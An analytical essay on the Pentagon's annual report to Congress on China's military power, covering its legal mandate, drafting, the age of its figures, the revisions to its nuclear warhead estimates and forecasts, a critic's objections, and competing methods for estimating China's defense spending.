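# The Pentagon's Annual Report on China's Military Power as a One-Sided Public Assessment of a Rival

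## The report and the law that requires it

The China Military Power Report is the common name for the annual report on China's armed forces that the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, sends to Congress. Congress first required it in a 1999 law, and the first edition came out in 2000. The Pentagon produces a classified version for congressional committees and an unclassified one that anyone can download. The report's main subject is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which despite its name includes China's navy, air force and rocket force. It also covers China's strategy, military budget, arms industry and pressure on Taiwan.

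Governments study each other's armies and mostly keep the results to themselves. The Pentagon's report publishes figures about China's forces that China will not release. *China's National Defense in 2000* (2000), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published four months after the Pentagon's first edition, does have sections on defense spending and on the restructuring of the armed forces. But Beijing does not publish the number of its nuclear warheads, so anyone who quotes such a number is quoting an outsider's estimate, very often the Pentagon's.

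A report of this kind is a unilateral public assessment, a published account of a rival's capabilities that one government makes without the rival's data, consent or confirmation. It differs from a treaty data exchange, in which both sides declare their own forces and often let the other side inspect them. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each country gave the other a count of its missiles, bombers and deployed warheads twice a year, and each could send inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check those numbers. It also differs from a voluntary register, in which states report on themselves without inspection. The best-known example is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which lists states' imports and exports of tanks, warships and other heavy weapons. A state that objects to something in the register can stop reporting, as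 China did for about a decade from the late 1990s in protest at US entries on arms sales to Taiwan.

A one-sided assessment is attractive because it needs nobody's cooperation. In late 2024 the PLA refused a meeting with the US defense secretary and ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top US military officer. The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), reports both incidents. An exchange of data would probably have stopped that winter. The drawback of a one-sided assessment is that nobody who knows the true figures has any duty to correct the published ones.

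### From a single study to an annual duty

Congress first asked for a single report. In June 1997 the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) included a section directing the secretary of defense to report on the future of China's military modernization through 2015, in both classified and unclassified form. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defense law, which Congress uses to create and amend such reporting duties. The House wanted the report to cover Chinese "grand strategy", a state's overall plan for combining its economic, diplomatic and military power. That phrase does not appear in the enacted section 1226, at least as quoted in the Department of Defense's *Future Military Capabilities and Strategy of the People's Republic of China* (1998), the study the Pentagon delivered that November.

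The following year Congress made the duty nearly permanent. Section 1202 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2000 restored grand strategy as a required topic, replaced the fixed horizon of 2015 with "the next 20 years", and required a new report every year. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress Pursuant to the FY2000 National Defense Authorization Act* (2000), opens by quoting that mandate. Its twenty-year horizon ended in 2020, so its forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

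The first edition came out late, on 22 June 2000. Taiwan Communiqué's *China's military threat continues* (2000), an article in a newsletter sympathetic to Taiwan, gave the deadline as 1 February and blamed the Clinton White House, which supposedly wanted no further trouble with Beijing. The article presented this as reported but named no source, so the motive is hearsay. The lateness is easier to believe, since the Pentagon then skipped 2001. A US government library record, the Federal Depository Library Program's *Annual report on the military power of the People’s Republic of China*, lists editions for 2000 and for every year from 2002 to 2009. The University of Southern California's page for the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000) also lists no 2001 edition. Counting from 2000 and leaving out 2001, the 2025 edition is the twenty-fifth.

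When the series resumed, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2002) listed gaps in the Pentagon's knowledge of China's military power as its first topic. This was a sensible place to start, since China supplies no information for the report.

The report's title changed in 2010. Section 1246 of that fiscal year's NDAA amended the old section 1202, replacing "military power" with "military and security developments involving the People's Republic of China". The amendment also required an account of contacts between the two militaries and of US strategy for those contacts, so the report now has several pages on them, including phone calls. Congressional staff still write "China Military Power Report", and the Senate's current defense bill, *S. 4784* (2026), would extend the reporting requirement in a section whose title refers to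 the "annual report on military power".

### What Congress wants to know

The original section 1202 called for "analyses and forecasts" on a list of subjects. Some were broad, such as the goals of Chinese strategy and China's efforts to become the leading power in Asia and a presence elsewhere. Several concerned Taiwan, including the balance in the Taiwan Strait and any challenge over the past year to the island's ability to deter an attack. Others covered military doctrine and China's attempts to obtain advanced technology, including by espionage. The section also required the size, location and capabilities of China's strategic (chiefly nuclear), land, sea and air forces, and most of the report's famous numbers come from that requirement.

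Because the law requires forecasts as well as analyses, every edition contains both estimates of how much of something exists now or existed at a stated date and projections of how much will exist later. New evidence can overturn an estimate the week after publication, but a projection for 2035 cannot be refuted for years. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge how accurate the Pentagon has been. The distinction matters most for the warhead figures.

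Congress keeps adding to the list of topics the report must cover. By 2025 the list had at least ten numbered paragraphs, several with subparagraphs, including one on Chinese overseas investments. The U.S. Senate's *China Military Power Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Ted Budd, would add purchases of foreign farmland, biotechnology, cooperation on nuclear and drone development, and the likely role of Chinese cyber capabilities in a war with the United States. It would also require the Pentagon to explain how China would conduct an invasion of Taiwan, a blockade, or a campaign of economic warfare by cyber means. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5180* (2025), introduced ten days earlier by Representative Brad Finstad, contains the same additions almost word for word. Other proposed additions include progress toward artificial general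 intelligence, which appears in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026).

The bills specify which subjects the report must cover but not how the Pentagon should count, so the report's writers decide what qualifies as a ship or an operational warhead.

### How the text comes together

The law makes the secretary of defense responsible for the report, but in practice the office of the under secretary of defense for policy leads the drafting. Intelligence agencies, including the Pentagon's own Defense Intelligence Agency, supply much of the material, and other departments comment before release. The policy office is not neutral, because it also runs the Pentagon's talks with the PLA. The Department of Defense's 2025 edition records a May 2024 video call between one of the policy office's assistant secretaries and the Chinese office for military cooperation. Some of the text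 is plainly policy, not intelligence. The preface to that edition calls US–China relations "stronger than they have been in many years" and explains what the administration wants in the region. The executive summary on the next page says a Chinese buildup has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable".

Before releasing the public version, officials remove what they consider damaging to national security. Intelligence sources and methods are the obvious example, since publishing the satellite image or intercepted call behind a figure would show Beijing what to hide next time. The public therefore usually gets the judgment without the evidence. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much else is removed, because they would need the classified version to compare.

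When the Pentagon reasons from public documents, it can show its evidence and readers can dispute its conclusions, which they can't do with a bare count of missiles. In the 2025 edition, for example, the Pentagon infers that Beijing has moved from deterring Taiwan's independence toward compelling unification, citing China's military operations around the island and the wording of official statements. A February 2025 conference on Taiwan dropped a phrase about peaceful development across the Strait, and the government's annual work report in March omitted "peaceful unification". But the Pentagon also notes that the second phrase had appeared in only one work report in five years, and that a Chinese government office later reaffirmed peaceful unification as basic policy. Readers can therefore tell from this passage alone that the March omission is close to normal and proves little, and that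 the February one is better evidence.

Words of likelihood also need some decoding. US intelligence agencies follow a directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties such words to ranges of probability:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost certainly | 95–99% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| likely, probably | 55–80% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 20–45% |
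| very unlikely | 5–20% |
| almost no chance | 1–5% |

"Probably" is weaker than it sounds in ordinary speech. An agency that used the word correctly could be wrong in a fifth to nearly half of cases, while one that used "almost certainly" correctly would be wrong in at most one in twenty. The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood. An analyst may think an event 70 percent likely based on excellent or thin evidence, and is supposed to tell the reader which.

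The directive binds intelligence agencies, though, and the Pentagon's policy office is not one. A "probably" in the China report carries the official meaning if an intelligence analyst's sentence survived editing intact, but readers cannot tell whether it did. Many of the most quotable sentences have no probability word. The 2025 summary first lists the goals that the PLA must be able to achieve by 2027, including a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. It then restates them, introduced by "in other words", as a claim without qualification that Beijing expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Armies miss such targets, and their leaders often know it, so an order to be ready by a certain date does not establish that the leaders expect to be ready. Inferring that expectation from the order is a judgment, and a probability word would have marked it as one.

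### The age of the figures

Each edition is labeled with its year of publication, but its figures are older. The 2025 edition came out on 23 December 2025, according to *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Two of the edition's five chapters, those on the PLA's capabilities and on its operations, have "in 2024" in their titles. The edition broadly describes the PLA of 2024, though its first chapter also discusses Chinese political meetings held in February and March 2025.

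A count that was right at the end of 2024 was therefore a year old when the report was published. If the next edition also arrives in December, the count will be two years old before a newer one replaces it. News coverage tends to obscure the age of the figures. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025), which appeared the day after the report, presented the findings in the present tense, as headlines do.

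Official reports on threats can be published without a long lag. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) in March 2026. The assessment uses information available as of 14 March, a date given in its introduction. Neither the preface nor the executive summary of the 2025 China report gives such a date. The threat assessment covers the whole world and has far less space for each country, which may make it faster to produce. Still, giving a cutoff date would take only one sentence. Without one, it is safest to date each figure by the sentence it appears in, not by the year on the cover.

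### Whether the duty outlives January 2027

When Finstad and the two senators introduced their bills in September 2025, Section 1202 was set to end on 31 January 2027. Both bills would move that date to 31 January 2030. Finstad had already tried a faster route in late August, when he offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have written the same extension into the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

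That NDAA became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It extended the parallel report on Iran's military power, according to a summary headed House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA*. It is less clear whether it also extended the China report, which is required until at least 31 January 2027. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would carry the requirement through 31 January 2032. This does not settle the question, because the bill could be adding five years to the 2027 date or two years to an earlier extension to 2030.

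As of 5 December 2026, the extension to 2032 is still a proposal. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill had failed by 50 to 46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In early December, leaders of the two chambers were still assembling a final package. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal wrote on 4 December that the text might appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The extension's chances look decent because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. But negotiators can drop a single provision from a bill that size, and the Senate version also contains a section repealing other reporting requirements.

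If the requirement lapsed, the Pentagon could still publish the report but would no longer have to. An administration that found the report awkward while relations with Beijing were improving could skip a year, this time without breaking the law.

There was no sign of the 2026 edition in the press by early December, but that means little because the previous two editions appeared on 18 and 23 December. The 2025 edition is the latest known, and its figures for 2024 are the ones currently cited.

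## How the warhead estimates changed from 2020 to 2025

In its 2020 edition, the Pentagon estimated China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. By mid-2024, its estimate had passed 600. Every edition in between also contains a projection, so the six editions from 2020 to 2025 form a forecasting record. The record is unusual because the Pentagon also publishes the only official figures for checking its projections.

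| Edition | Date the estimate refers to | Warheads estimated | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020 | low 200s | at least double by 2030 |
| 2021 | – | no headline estimate | up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | undated (edition covers events to the end of 2021) | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued |
| 2023 | May 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030, more by 2035 |
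| 2024 | mid-2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030, more by 2035 |
| 2025 | end of 2024 | low 600s | over 1,000 by 2030, nothing for 2035 |

The 2020 figures come from the Department of Defense's 2023 edition, where the Pentagon repeated them before giving new ones. The Pentagon repeated them again in the next two editions, but by 2025 it had shortened "at least double" to "double". This makes the old forecast look more definite, and therefore more wrong, than it was.

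The 2021 row has no estimate because the numbers that drew attention that year were projections. ABC7, a Los Angeles television station, quoted the Pentagon's warning that China might have up to 700 "deliverable" warheads by 2027 and likely intended to have at least 1,000 by 2030. Erickson (2021), a scholar of China's navy, highlighted the same edition's projection that by around 2027 China would have roughly 200 warheads on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, with a range above about 5,500 km) able to threaten the United States.

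Subtracting one row from another gives only a rough measure of growth. The "over 400" in the Department of Defense's 2022 edition is undated and could describe any point between the end of 2021 and publication in late November 2022. Officials also tend to give thresholds rather than exact numbers, so "over 500" followed by "over 600" could mean an increase of 120 (from 510 to 630) or of 15 (from 590 to 605).

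### Why the numbers moved

An estimate can change because China has built more warheads, because US intelligence has learned of warheads or plans it had missed, or because the Pentagon has changed what it counts. Readers can only occasionally tell these causes apart from the reports alone.

The clearest case is the jump in the 2030 projection, from more than 400 warheads in the 2020 edition to at least 1,000 in the 2021 edition. The two editions were published only 14 months apart, and the later one added a single year of events, as the title of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *China Military Power Report Details Advances, Goals in 2020* (2021) indicates. Air & Space Forces Magazine also noted that the 2021 edition's coverage ended in December 2020. China cannot have built the extra 600 warheads in that time, and a redefinition would hardly account for so many. The Pentagon had instead changed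 its view of China's plans, as the word "intends" also suggests. Beijing may have adopted a new plan, or US intelligence may have discovered an existing one.

The rise in the count, from the low 200s to over 400, is harder to explain. If both figures are right, China added about 200 warheads in one to three years. The Pentagon attributed the rise to new production, writing in 2022 that China had "probably accelerated" its nuclear expansion in 2021. Some of the expansion is beyond doubt, since outside researchers have photographs of the new missile silos. But the silos don't show how many warheads China has, and part of the increase could be warheads that the Pentagon had failed to count in 2020.

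The Pentagon has not revised its 2020 estimate of China's warhead stockpile. Its 2024 report says that in 2020 the department "estimated" a stockpile in the low 200s, which is true even if the estimate was wrong. A statistical office that discovers an undercount normally revises the figures for earlier years too, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from correcting past figures.

From 2022 to 2024 the Pentagon counted "operational" warheads, and it later applied the same word to its 2020 figure. It did not define the term where the numbers appear. Under New START, US and Russian officials counted as deployed the warheads mounted on deployed long-range missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. "Operational" can't mean "deployed" in that sense, because the Pentagon wrote in the 2022 edition that China almost certainly kept most of its nuclear force with launchers, missiles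 and warheads apart. Most of the 400 operational warheads must therefore have been in storage. The word probably means finished and usable, as opposed to retired or half-built. "Deliverable", the 2021 term, sounds narrower, since it would exclude a finished warhead with no missile or aircraft to carry it.

The 2025 edition dropped the word "operational" and referred only to a "stockpile of nuclear warheads". The word may have been cut because the report was much shorter, or the estimate may cover a broader category. Neither possibility explains why growth stalled, because a total stockpile is at least as large as its operational part, and switching to the broader count would, if anything, have raised the figure. The reported slowdown therefore reflects either a real change in Chinese production or a change in what US intelligence believes about it.

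### A slower year and the same forecast

The Department of Defense's 2025 edition says China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024, reflecting slower production than in previous years. It also says China is still on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, which seems at first to contradict the slowdown.

The estimate of 600 warheads at the end of 2024 is compatible with the projection of 1,000 at the end of 2030. Reaching 1,000 would take 400 more warheads in six years, or about 67 a year. As steady percentage growth, that is (1,000/600)^(1/6) − 1, or about 8.9 percent a year, which would add about 53 warheads in 2025 and 82 in 2030. The estimate rose by roughly 100 a year in the preceding editions, so China could add warheads a third more slowly and still reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

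Starting from 620 warheads instead of 600 lowers the increase needed to reach 1,000 to 63 a year. If "by 2030" means the beginning of that year, the required increase rises to 80 a year, which is still below 100. The earlier forecast left room for slower growth. At 100 a year, China would have reached 1,200 warheads by the end of 2030, so it could have stopped production for two full years and still reached 1,000.

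The Pentagon gave no figure for the slower production rate in 2024, but interpolation gives a rough estimate. If the stockpile was 500 in May 2023 and 600 at the end of June 2024, it was about 555 at the end of 2023. If it then reached 620 by the end of 2024, China added about 65 warheads that year, which is close to the annual rate needed to reach the 2030 forecast. Because the inputs are rounded thresholds, this estimate could easily be off by several dozen warheads, so it shows little more than that the Pentagon's account is internally consistent.

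The projected minimum for 2030 has been about 1,000 warheads in every edition since 2021 that gives a figure for that year. This forecast is so loose that most new information wouldn't contradict it. If China added only 40 warheads a year, it would have about 840 by the end of 2030, and the Pentagon would need to lower its projection. Readers can't tell how close China came to that rate in 2024, because they don't have the figure for that year. The Pentagon's stated certainty also varies, even within the 2023 edition, where China "will probably have" over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 in the executive summary but "will have" them in the nuclear chapter.

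The Pentagon did not say why production slowed, but the 2025 edition contains some possible explanations. China planned to start the first of two fast breeder reactors at Xiapu in 2023, but the reactor was probably still in testing. These reactors would restore China's ability to make weapons-grade plutonium, which it has not produced in quantity since the early 1990s. But a reactor has to breed the plutonium and a reprocessing plant has to separate it before a factory can shape it into a warhead core. Even a reactor that had started on schedule would have contributed little by the end of 2024, so the delay matters more for the second half of the decade.

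Corruption is another possible explanation. Chinese investigators have targeted managers at the China National Nuclear Corporation, the state company that runs much of the country's nuclear industry, and the company's head had missed public events since at least January 2025. The purges also reached the leadership of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. The Pentagon linked the purges to military readiness and to faulty equipment, including malfunctioning silo lids, but not to warhead output. It is only a reasonable guess that the purges slowed output.

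### Schneider's objection

In July 2026, Schneider (2026) disputed the reported slowdown in detail in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. He argued that it makes no sense for China to build warheads more slowly while adding more missiles and bombers to carry them. Mark Schneider held several Pentagon posts on nuclear forces and arms control and now works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. He knows the subject well, and parts of his case hold up.

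In December 2025 The Washington Post reported, based on satellite images, that China had been overhauling the plants that make warhead components, including plutonium cores. The new buildings show that China wants to be able to make more warheads, but they don't show how many it made in 2024, and a plant may well make fewer while it is being rebuilt.

Schneider is more persuasive on plutonium. He cites a 2021 study by John Swegle and Christopher Yeaw, which found that China had enough for 860 to 1,300 weapons. Even the lower figure is well above the low 600s, so a plutonium shortage is a poor explanation for the slow growth in 2024. But if the lower figure is right, China will run out about 140 warheads short of the 1,000 forecast for 2030, unless the reactors start working or it adopts designs that use less plutonium. Schneider also cites a 2019 estimate that China had material for 3,878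 warheads, which is three to four and a half times what Swegle and Yeaw found, so at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report credited China with 400 ICBMs and 550 ICBM launchers, the silos and trucks from which the missiles are fired. At least 150 of those launchers must have been empty. China had dug hundreds of silos faster than it filled them. In every other class of land-based missile that the Pentagon lists, China has more missiles than launchers, with 1,300 medium-range missiles for 300 launchers, for example.

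Schneider reports that the 2025 totals are unchanged, at 550 and 400. Yet the Pentagon disclosed for the first time that China had likely loaded more than 100 silos in its three new fields. He thinks the Pentagon wants people to believe that China keeps filling silos without building any ICBMs.

The numbers are consistent with something close to that. The three fields have 320 silos. If the 550 launchers include all of them, 230 launchers are elsewhere. If each of those has one missile, 170 of the 400 missiles remain for the new fields. China could thus have loaded "more than 100" silos with missiles already counted in the 2024 total, because moving a missile from storage to a silo doesn't change the number of missiles. Every ICBM total in these editions is a multiple of 50, so rounding might also hide some production, such as 20 new missiles. The Pentagon may also have just reprinted last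 year's table, which would be a fair but separate complaint.

Schneider concludes from the same totals that "more than 100" loaded silos really means about 150, but he does not show how. Subtracting 400 missiles from 550 launchers gives 150, but that is the minimum number of launchers without a missile. The true number of loaded silos may still be near 150, and the allocation above is consistent with that, but the totals do not establish it.

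In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that publishes its own counts of nuclear forces, estimated that China had about 600 warheads and 30 loaded silos. Schneider subtracts those 30 silos from the Pentagon's 100 and treats the difference as at least 70 new warheads on the silo force alone. Earlier editions of the Pentagon report implied about 100 new warheads a year for the entire arsenal, so he asks where the slowdown is.

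The subtraction does not measure a change because the two numbers come from different sources. The Federation works from public evidence and the Pentagon has classified sources, so the Pentagon could have known about loaded silos that the Federation could not confirm. The Pentagon had published no earlier figure to compare with its own. In 2023 and 2024 it wrote only that China had loaded "at least some" ICBMs into the new silos.

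Even if China did load 70 more silos, each with a single-warhead missile, it could have added anywhere from zero to 70 new warheads to its stockpile. China has long kept many warheads in storage, away from their missiles, and could mount some of these. It could also move warheads from older missiles, or leave some of the new missiles without any. The two observers nearly agree on the number of warheads, at about 600, but differ more than threefold on the number of loaded silos, so a count of loaded silos does little to narrow the estimate of the stockpile.

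If all 70 were new and made up most of a year's production, then production had fallen below 100, as the Pentagon reported. Schneider would answer that China was also arming other systems, such as intermediate-range missiles and bombers. That may be so, but he gives no count of warheads for them, and his question can't be answered without one.

Schneider then suggests, citing the analyst Richard Fisher, that the silos hold a version of the DF-31 missile that carries several warheads, which could make the increase up to five to eight times as great. That would turn 70 warheads into 350 to 560, more than half of the stockpile as the Pentagon counts it. Five to eight warheads would also be a lot for this missile, since in the 2024 edition the Pentagon credited the DF-41, which Schneider himself calls much more capable, with no more than three.

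His complaints about what the Pentagon left out are stronger than his arithmetic. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, the warhead estimate was more recent than most of the report, but the 2025 estimate only ran through the end of 2024, a year before publication. The missing figure for 2035 is also a real gap, but it predates the 2025 edition he emphasizes. Only the 2022 edition gives a figure, about 1,500 warheads, which assumed that China would continue its pace. In 2023 the Pentagon described growth "in line with previous estimates" without saying which estimates it meant. The nuclear section of the 2025 edition had no warhead projection beyond 2030, although the law requires the report to look 20 years ahead.

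The government was still making such forecasts in 2025. Schneider quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators that March that China's stockpile would probably at least triple by 2035. Tripling a stockpile of about 600 would bring it to 1,800. The omission of a forecast nine months later therefore looks deliberate, and the Pentagon did not explain it.

Schneider would fill the gap with far higher numbers, citing Fisher's projection of 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. To reach that range from 620 at the end of 2024, China would have to add about 520 to 695 warheads a year, at least five times the pace of its fastest recent years. Giving the projection to the single warhead is also too precise for a range of nearly 2,000.

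Schneider ends by proposing that the slowdown finding comes from Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis inside the US government, or both. This is conjecture. He offers a motive, since Beijing might want to discourage a US buildup, and an opportunity, since US counterintelligence is weak and production rates are hard to observe. But he does not identify a false report, a double agent or an analyst who was fooled. His argument depends on his claim that no other explanation is apparent, when a slower year of production is an obvious one. Deception would also have to explain why the Pentagon's estimate tripled in the years just before. Schneider would presumably reply that Beijing has more to hide now that a Trump administration might respond.

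### Scoring the forecasts

The 2020 forecast that China's stockpile would "at least double" in a decade was technically correct but practically useless, because it set only a minimum. China passed that minimum by May 2023 at the latest, about seven years early. Doubling in a decade takes growth of about 7 percent a year, but by the Pentagon's later figures, the stockpile grew by more than 25 percent a year between 2020 and 2024.

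The 2021 forecasts for 2027 also look low. At 67 warheads a year from a base of 600, China would pass 700 in mid-2026 and have about 800 at the end of 2027. The Pentagon's forecast of "up to 700" covered deliverable warheads, and its later estimates use a different term, so it could still claim the forecast was right. The projection of roughly 200 warheads on ICBMs by around 2027 is harder to defend. In the 2023 edition, the Pentagon estimated that China had about 350 ICBMs, all able to reach the continental United States. If China had one warhead for even 60 percent of them, it had passed 200 about four years earlier than projected.

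The 2022 forecast has been much more accurate. A steady rise from 400 warheads at the end of 2021 to 1,500 at the end of 2035 would add about 79 a year and reach about 636 at the end of 2024, almost exactly the Pentagon's current estimate of the stockpile. If the 400 referred to the end of 2022 instead, a steady rise would reach about 570 by the end of 2024, and China would be some 50 warheads ahead of the forecast. General Cotton told senators in 2025, in another statement that Schneider quotes, that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" his side had made. That description fits the 2020 forecast well but hardly fits the published 2022 forecast.

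The 2020 edition's minimum for 2030 is less than half the current minimum of "over 1,000" warheads. The estimate was too low because the Pentagon missed a change in Chinese policy, not because it extrapolated badly. Another such change could make the current figure too high or too low.

All of these tests compare the Pentagon's estimates only with each other. If US intelligence had missed a fifth of China's warheads every year since 2020, the growth rates would still be right and the forecasts would score the same, but every total would be too low. It is much more certain that the arsenal grew than that the totals are right, because without growth China would already have had about 600 warheads in 2020, nearly three times the Pentagon's estimate at the time. But without a Chinese count, nobody outside the government in Beijing can say whether "low 600s" is off by 20 warheads or by 200.

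## Estimates of defense spending and fleet size

China's defense spending and fleet size are easier to check than its warhead count. Beijing announces a defense budget every year, so the dispute is over what that budget omits and how to convert yuan to dollars. Because observers can see warships in harbor, the Pentagon's naval projections are the fairest test of its forecasting. But some of the change in both estimates between editions comes from how the Pentagon counts rather than from anything China did.

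### What the Pentagon adds to China's budget

In the 2025 edition, the Department of Defense estimates that China probably spent $304–377 billion on defense in 2024, or 32 to 63 percent more than the announced budget of $231 billion. The Pentagon counts the announced budget plus the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary internal security force), provincial security spending, veterans' affairs, mobilization activities, defense-related research and development, and capital spending.

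Together these additions come to between $73 billion and $146 billion. The Pentagon gives a figure for only one of them, the People's Armed Police, at about $23.5 billion, so readers can't reproduce the estimate. The other five must account for between $50 billion and $122 billion. That range might be so wide because of doubt about research costs, or about how much provincial policing belongs in a military total.

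In the previous edition, the Department of Defense estimated China's 2024 spending at $330–450 billion, 40 to 90 percent above the announced budget. In the 2025 edition, it lowered the top of the 2024 range by $73 billion. The spending pages of that edition do not mention the earlier range or explain the change.

The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon changed its method. It described the older range as a survey of multiple models that used both market exchange rates and purchasing power, an adjustment for price differences between countries. The newer edition lists the added items but doesn't mention purchasing power. If the Pentagon dropped that adjustment, the upper end would fall even if its estimate of China's spending in yuan had not changed. The older edition's percentages are also slightly imprecise. They imply an announced budget of about $236 billion, but Beijing had announced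 $220 billion for 2023 and $231 billion for 2024. Rounding could explain the gap with the 2024 figure.

Early editions put the total much further above the official budget. In 2002 the Pentagon thought that China's real spending might be upwards of four times the announced figure, according to CSIS ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015). The 2007 edition gave a range of $85–125 billion against an announced $45 billion, or roughly 90 to 180 percent more. CSIS plausibly suggests that Beijing's figures may have become more accurate, but the percentage could also have fallen because the Pentagon stopped counting something or changed how it converts yuan. The editions don't give enough detail to separate these causes.

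Two outside estimates for 2024 fall within the 2025 edition's range and below the 2024 edition's. An earlier version of the CSIS ChinaPower Project page lists them as $313.7 billion, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and $325 billion, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The unexplained revision was therefore probably an improvement.

### Turning yuan into dollars

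The same budget in yuan can convert to different dollar amounts. According to the CSIS ChinaPower Project, China's official defense budget for 2025 was worth $244.8 billion at the exchange rate on the day it was announced and $250.3 billion at the year's average rate. The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity makes a much larger difference.

A market exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. A purchasing-power rate is the number of yuan that would buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) gives military pay figures that illustrate the difference. A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month, or $1,014 at the market rate of 7.2 yuan per dollar. An American sergeant with similar time in the rank earns about $2,730. If the two do the same job, 7,300 yuan buys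 in China what $2,730 buys in America, so the purchasing-power rate for sergeants is 7,300/2,730, or about 2.7 yuan per dollar.

The market figure better indicates what China could buy abroad with the money, while the purchasing-power figure better indicates how many sergeants it can hire. *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), an appendix by the same three researchers, converts total military personnel costs of 494.3 billion yuan into $68.7 billion at the market rate and $146.5 billion at purchasing power.

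For machinery, by contrast, adjusting for purchasing power lowers the dollar value. In the World Bank's 2017 price survey, a dollar's worth of equipment cost 9.3 yuan in China, when the market rate was 6.8. Equipment costing 930 million yuan would be worth $137 million at the market rate but only $100 million at purchasing power parity. Such high equipment prices are surprising in the world's largest manufacturer. Fravel and colleagues attribute them to China's dependence on imported components and machine tools, trade barriers, and the expense of learning to make advanced technology at home. Using a single purchasing power rate for the whole economy, which was 4.2 yuan per dollar that year, ignores these higher equipment prices and makes the weapons budget look much bigger.

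### The $700 billion claim

In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan told Congress that US intelligence put China's defense budget at the equivalent of about $700 billion, more than triple the official figure. Business Insider reported that Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, later tried to reconstruct that estimate and arrived at $711 billion for 2022. Both figures are far above any in the Pentagon's report and would mean that China spends nearly as much as the United States.

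Fravel and colleagues argue that the high estimates contain two errors. One is that analysts add veterans' benefits, coast guards and research to China's total without adding the same items to the American one, although the US also pays for veterans and its coast guard outside the Pentagon budget. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study took research out of the American figure and compared the result with a Chinese figure that had research added. A 2023 bill on Chinese defense spending would have required analysts to count civilian projects with military uses, but only for China.

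The other error is in converting yuan to dollars. Some studies convert wages at a special low rate, which raises the dollar value of China's personnel spending, and then convert weapons spending at the economy-wide rate, which raises its dollar value too. The economist Peter Robertson calculated a rate of 1.2 yuan per dollar for Chinese military labor in 2019. At that rate, a Chinese sergeant's pay would count as about $6,100 a month, more than twice what the American sergeant earns.

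The three researchers use separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment, and estimate China's 2024 spending at $471 billion, or $474 billion with newer World Bank prices. They estimate comparable US spending at $1.2–1.3 trillion, so China spends 36 to 38 percent as much as the United States.

| Estimate of China's spending in 2024 | Billion dollars | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Announced budget | 231 | market rate |
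| SIPRI | 313.7 | market rate |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 325 | market rate |
| Pentagon, 2025 edition | 304–377 | not stated |
| Pentagon, 2024 edition | 330–450 | market rate and purchasing power |
| Fravel and colleagues | 333 | market rate |
| Fravel and colleagues | 471 | purchasing power |

The ratio of Chinese to American spending hardly depends on the $369 billion for the Department of Veterans Affairs in the American total. Including that money can look biased, since hospital care for people who served decades ago doesn't deter anyone. But China's official budget alone, adjusted for purchasing power, is $321 billion, which is also 38 percent of the Pentagon's $846 billion budget. The ratio jumps only when the comparison uses different rules for each side. Dividing China's full $471 billion by the Pentagon's budget alone gives 56 percent.

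Their conversion of the weapons budget is less reliable. It uses a World Bank rate based on civilian machinery prices, and China's state shipyards may build warships far more cheaply than that rate implies. The three researchers also argue that a country spending $700 billion a year would have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines, carriers and naval tonnage than China does. This check is useful but weak, because countries build their fleets over decades. China could match American spending this year and still have the smaller fleet by tonnage for a long time.

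The analysts they criticize do not appear to have published a reply. The closest to one is Robertson (2023), in *The Military Rise of China*, which came out before the critique. Robertson estimates that China's defense budget is 60 percent larger than market-rate figures suggest and equals 59 percent of the American budget. Adding 60 percent to the market-rate total of $333 billion gives about $533 billion, which is still short of $700 billion. The gap between 59 percent and 36 percent may also come largely from the figure used for American spending, since 59 percent is close to the 56 percent above.

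### Equipment at American prices

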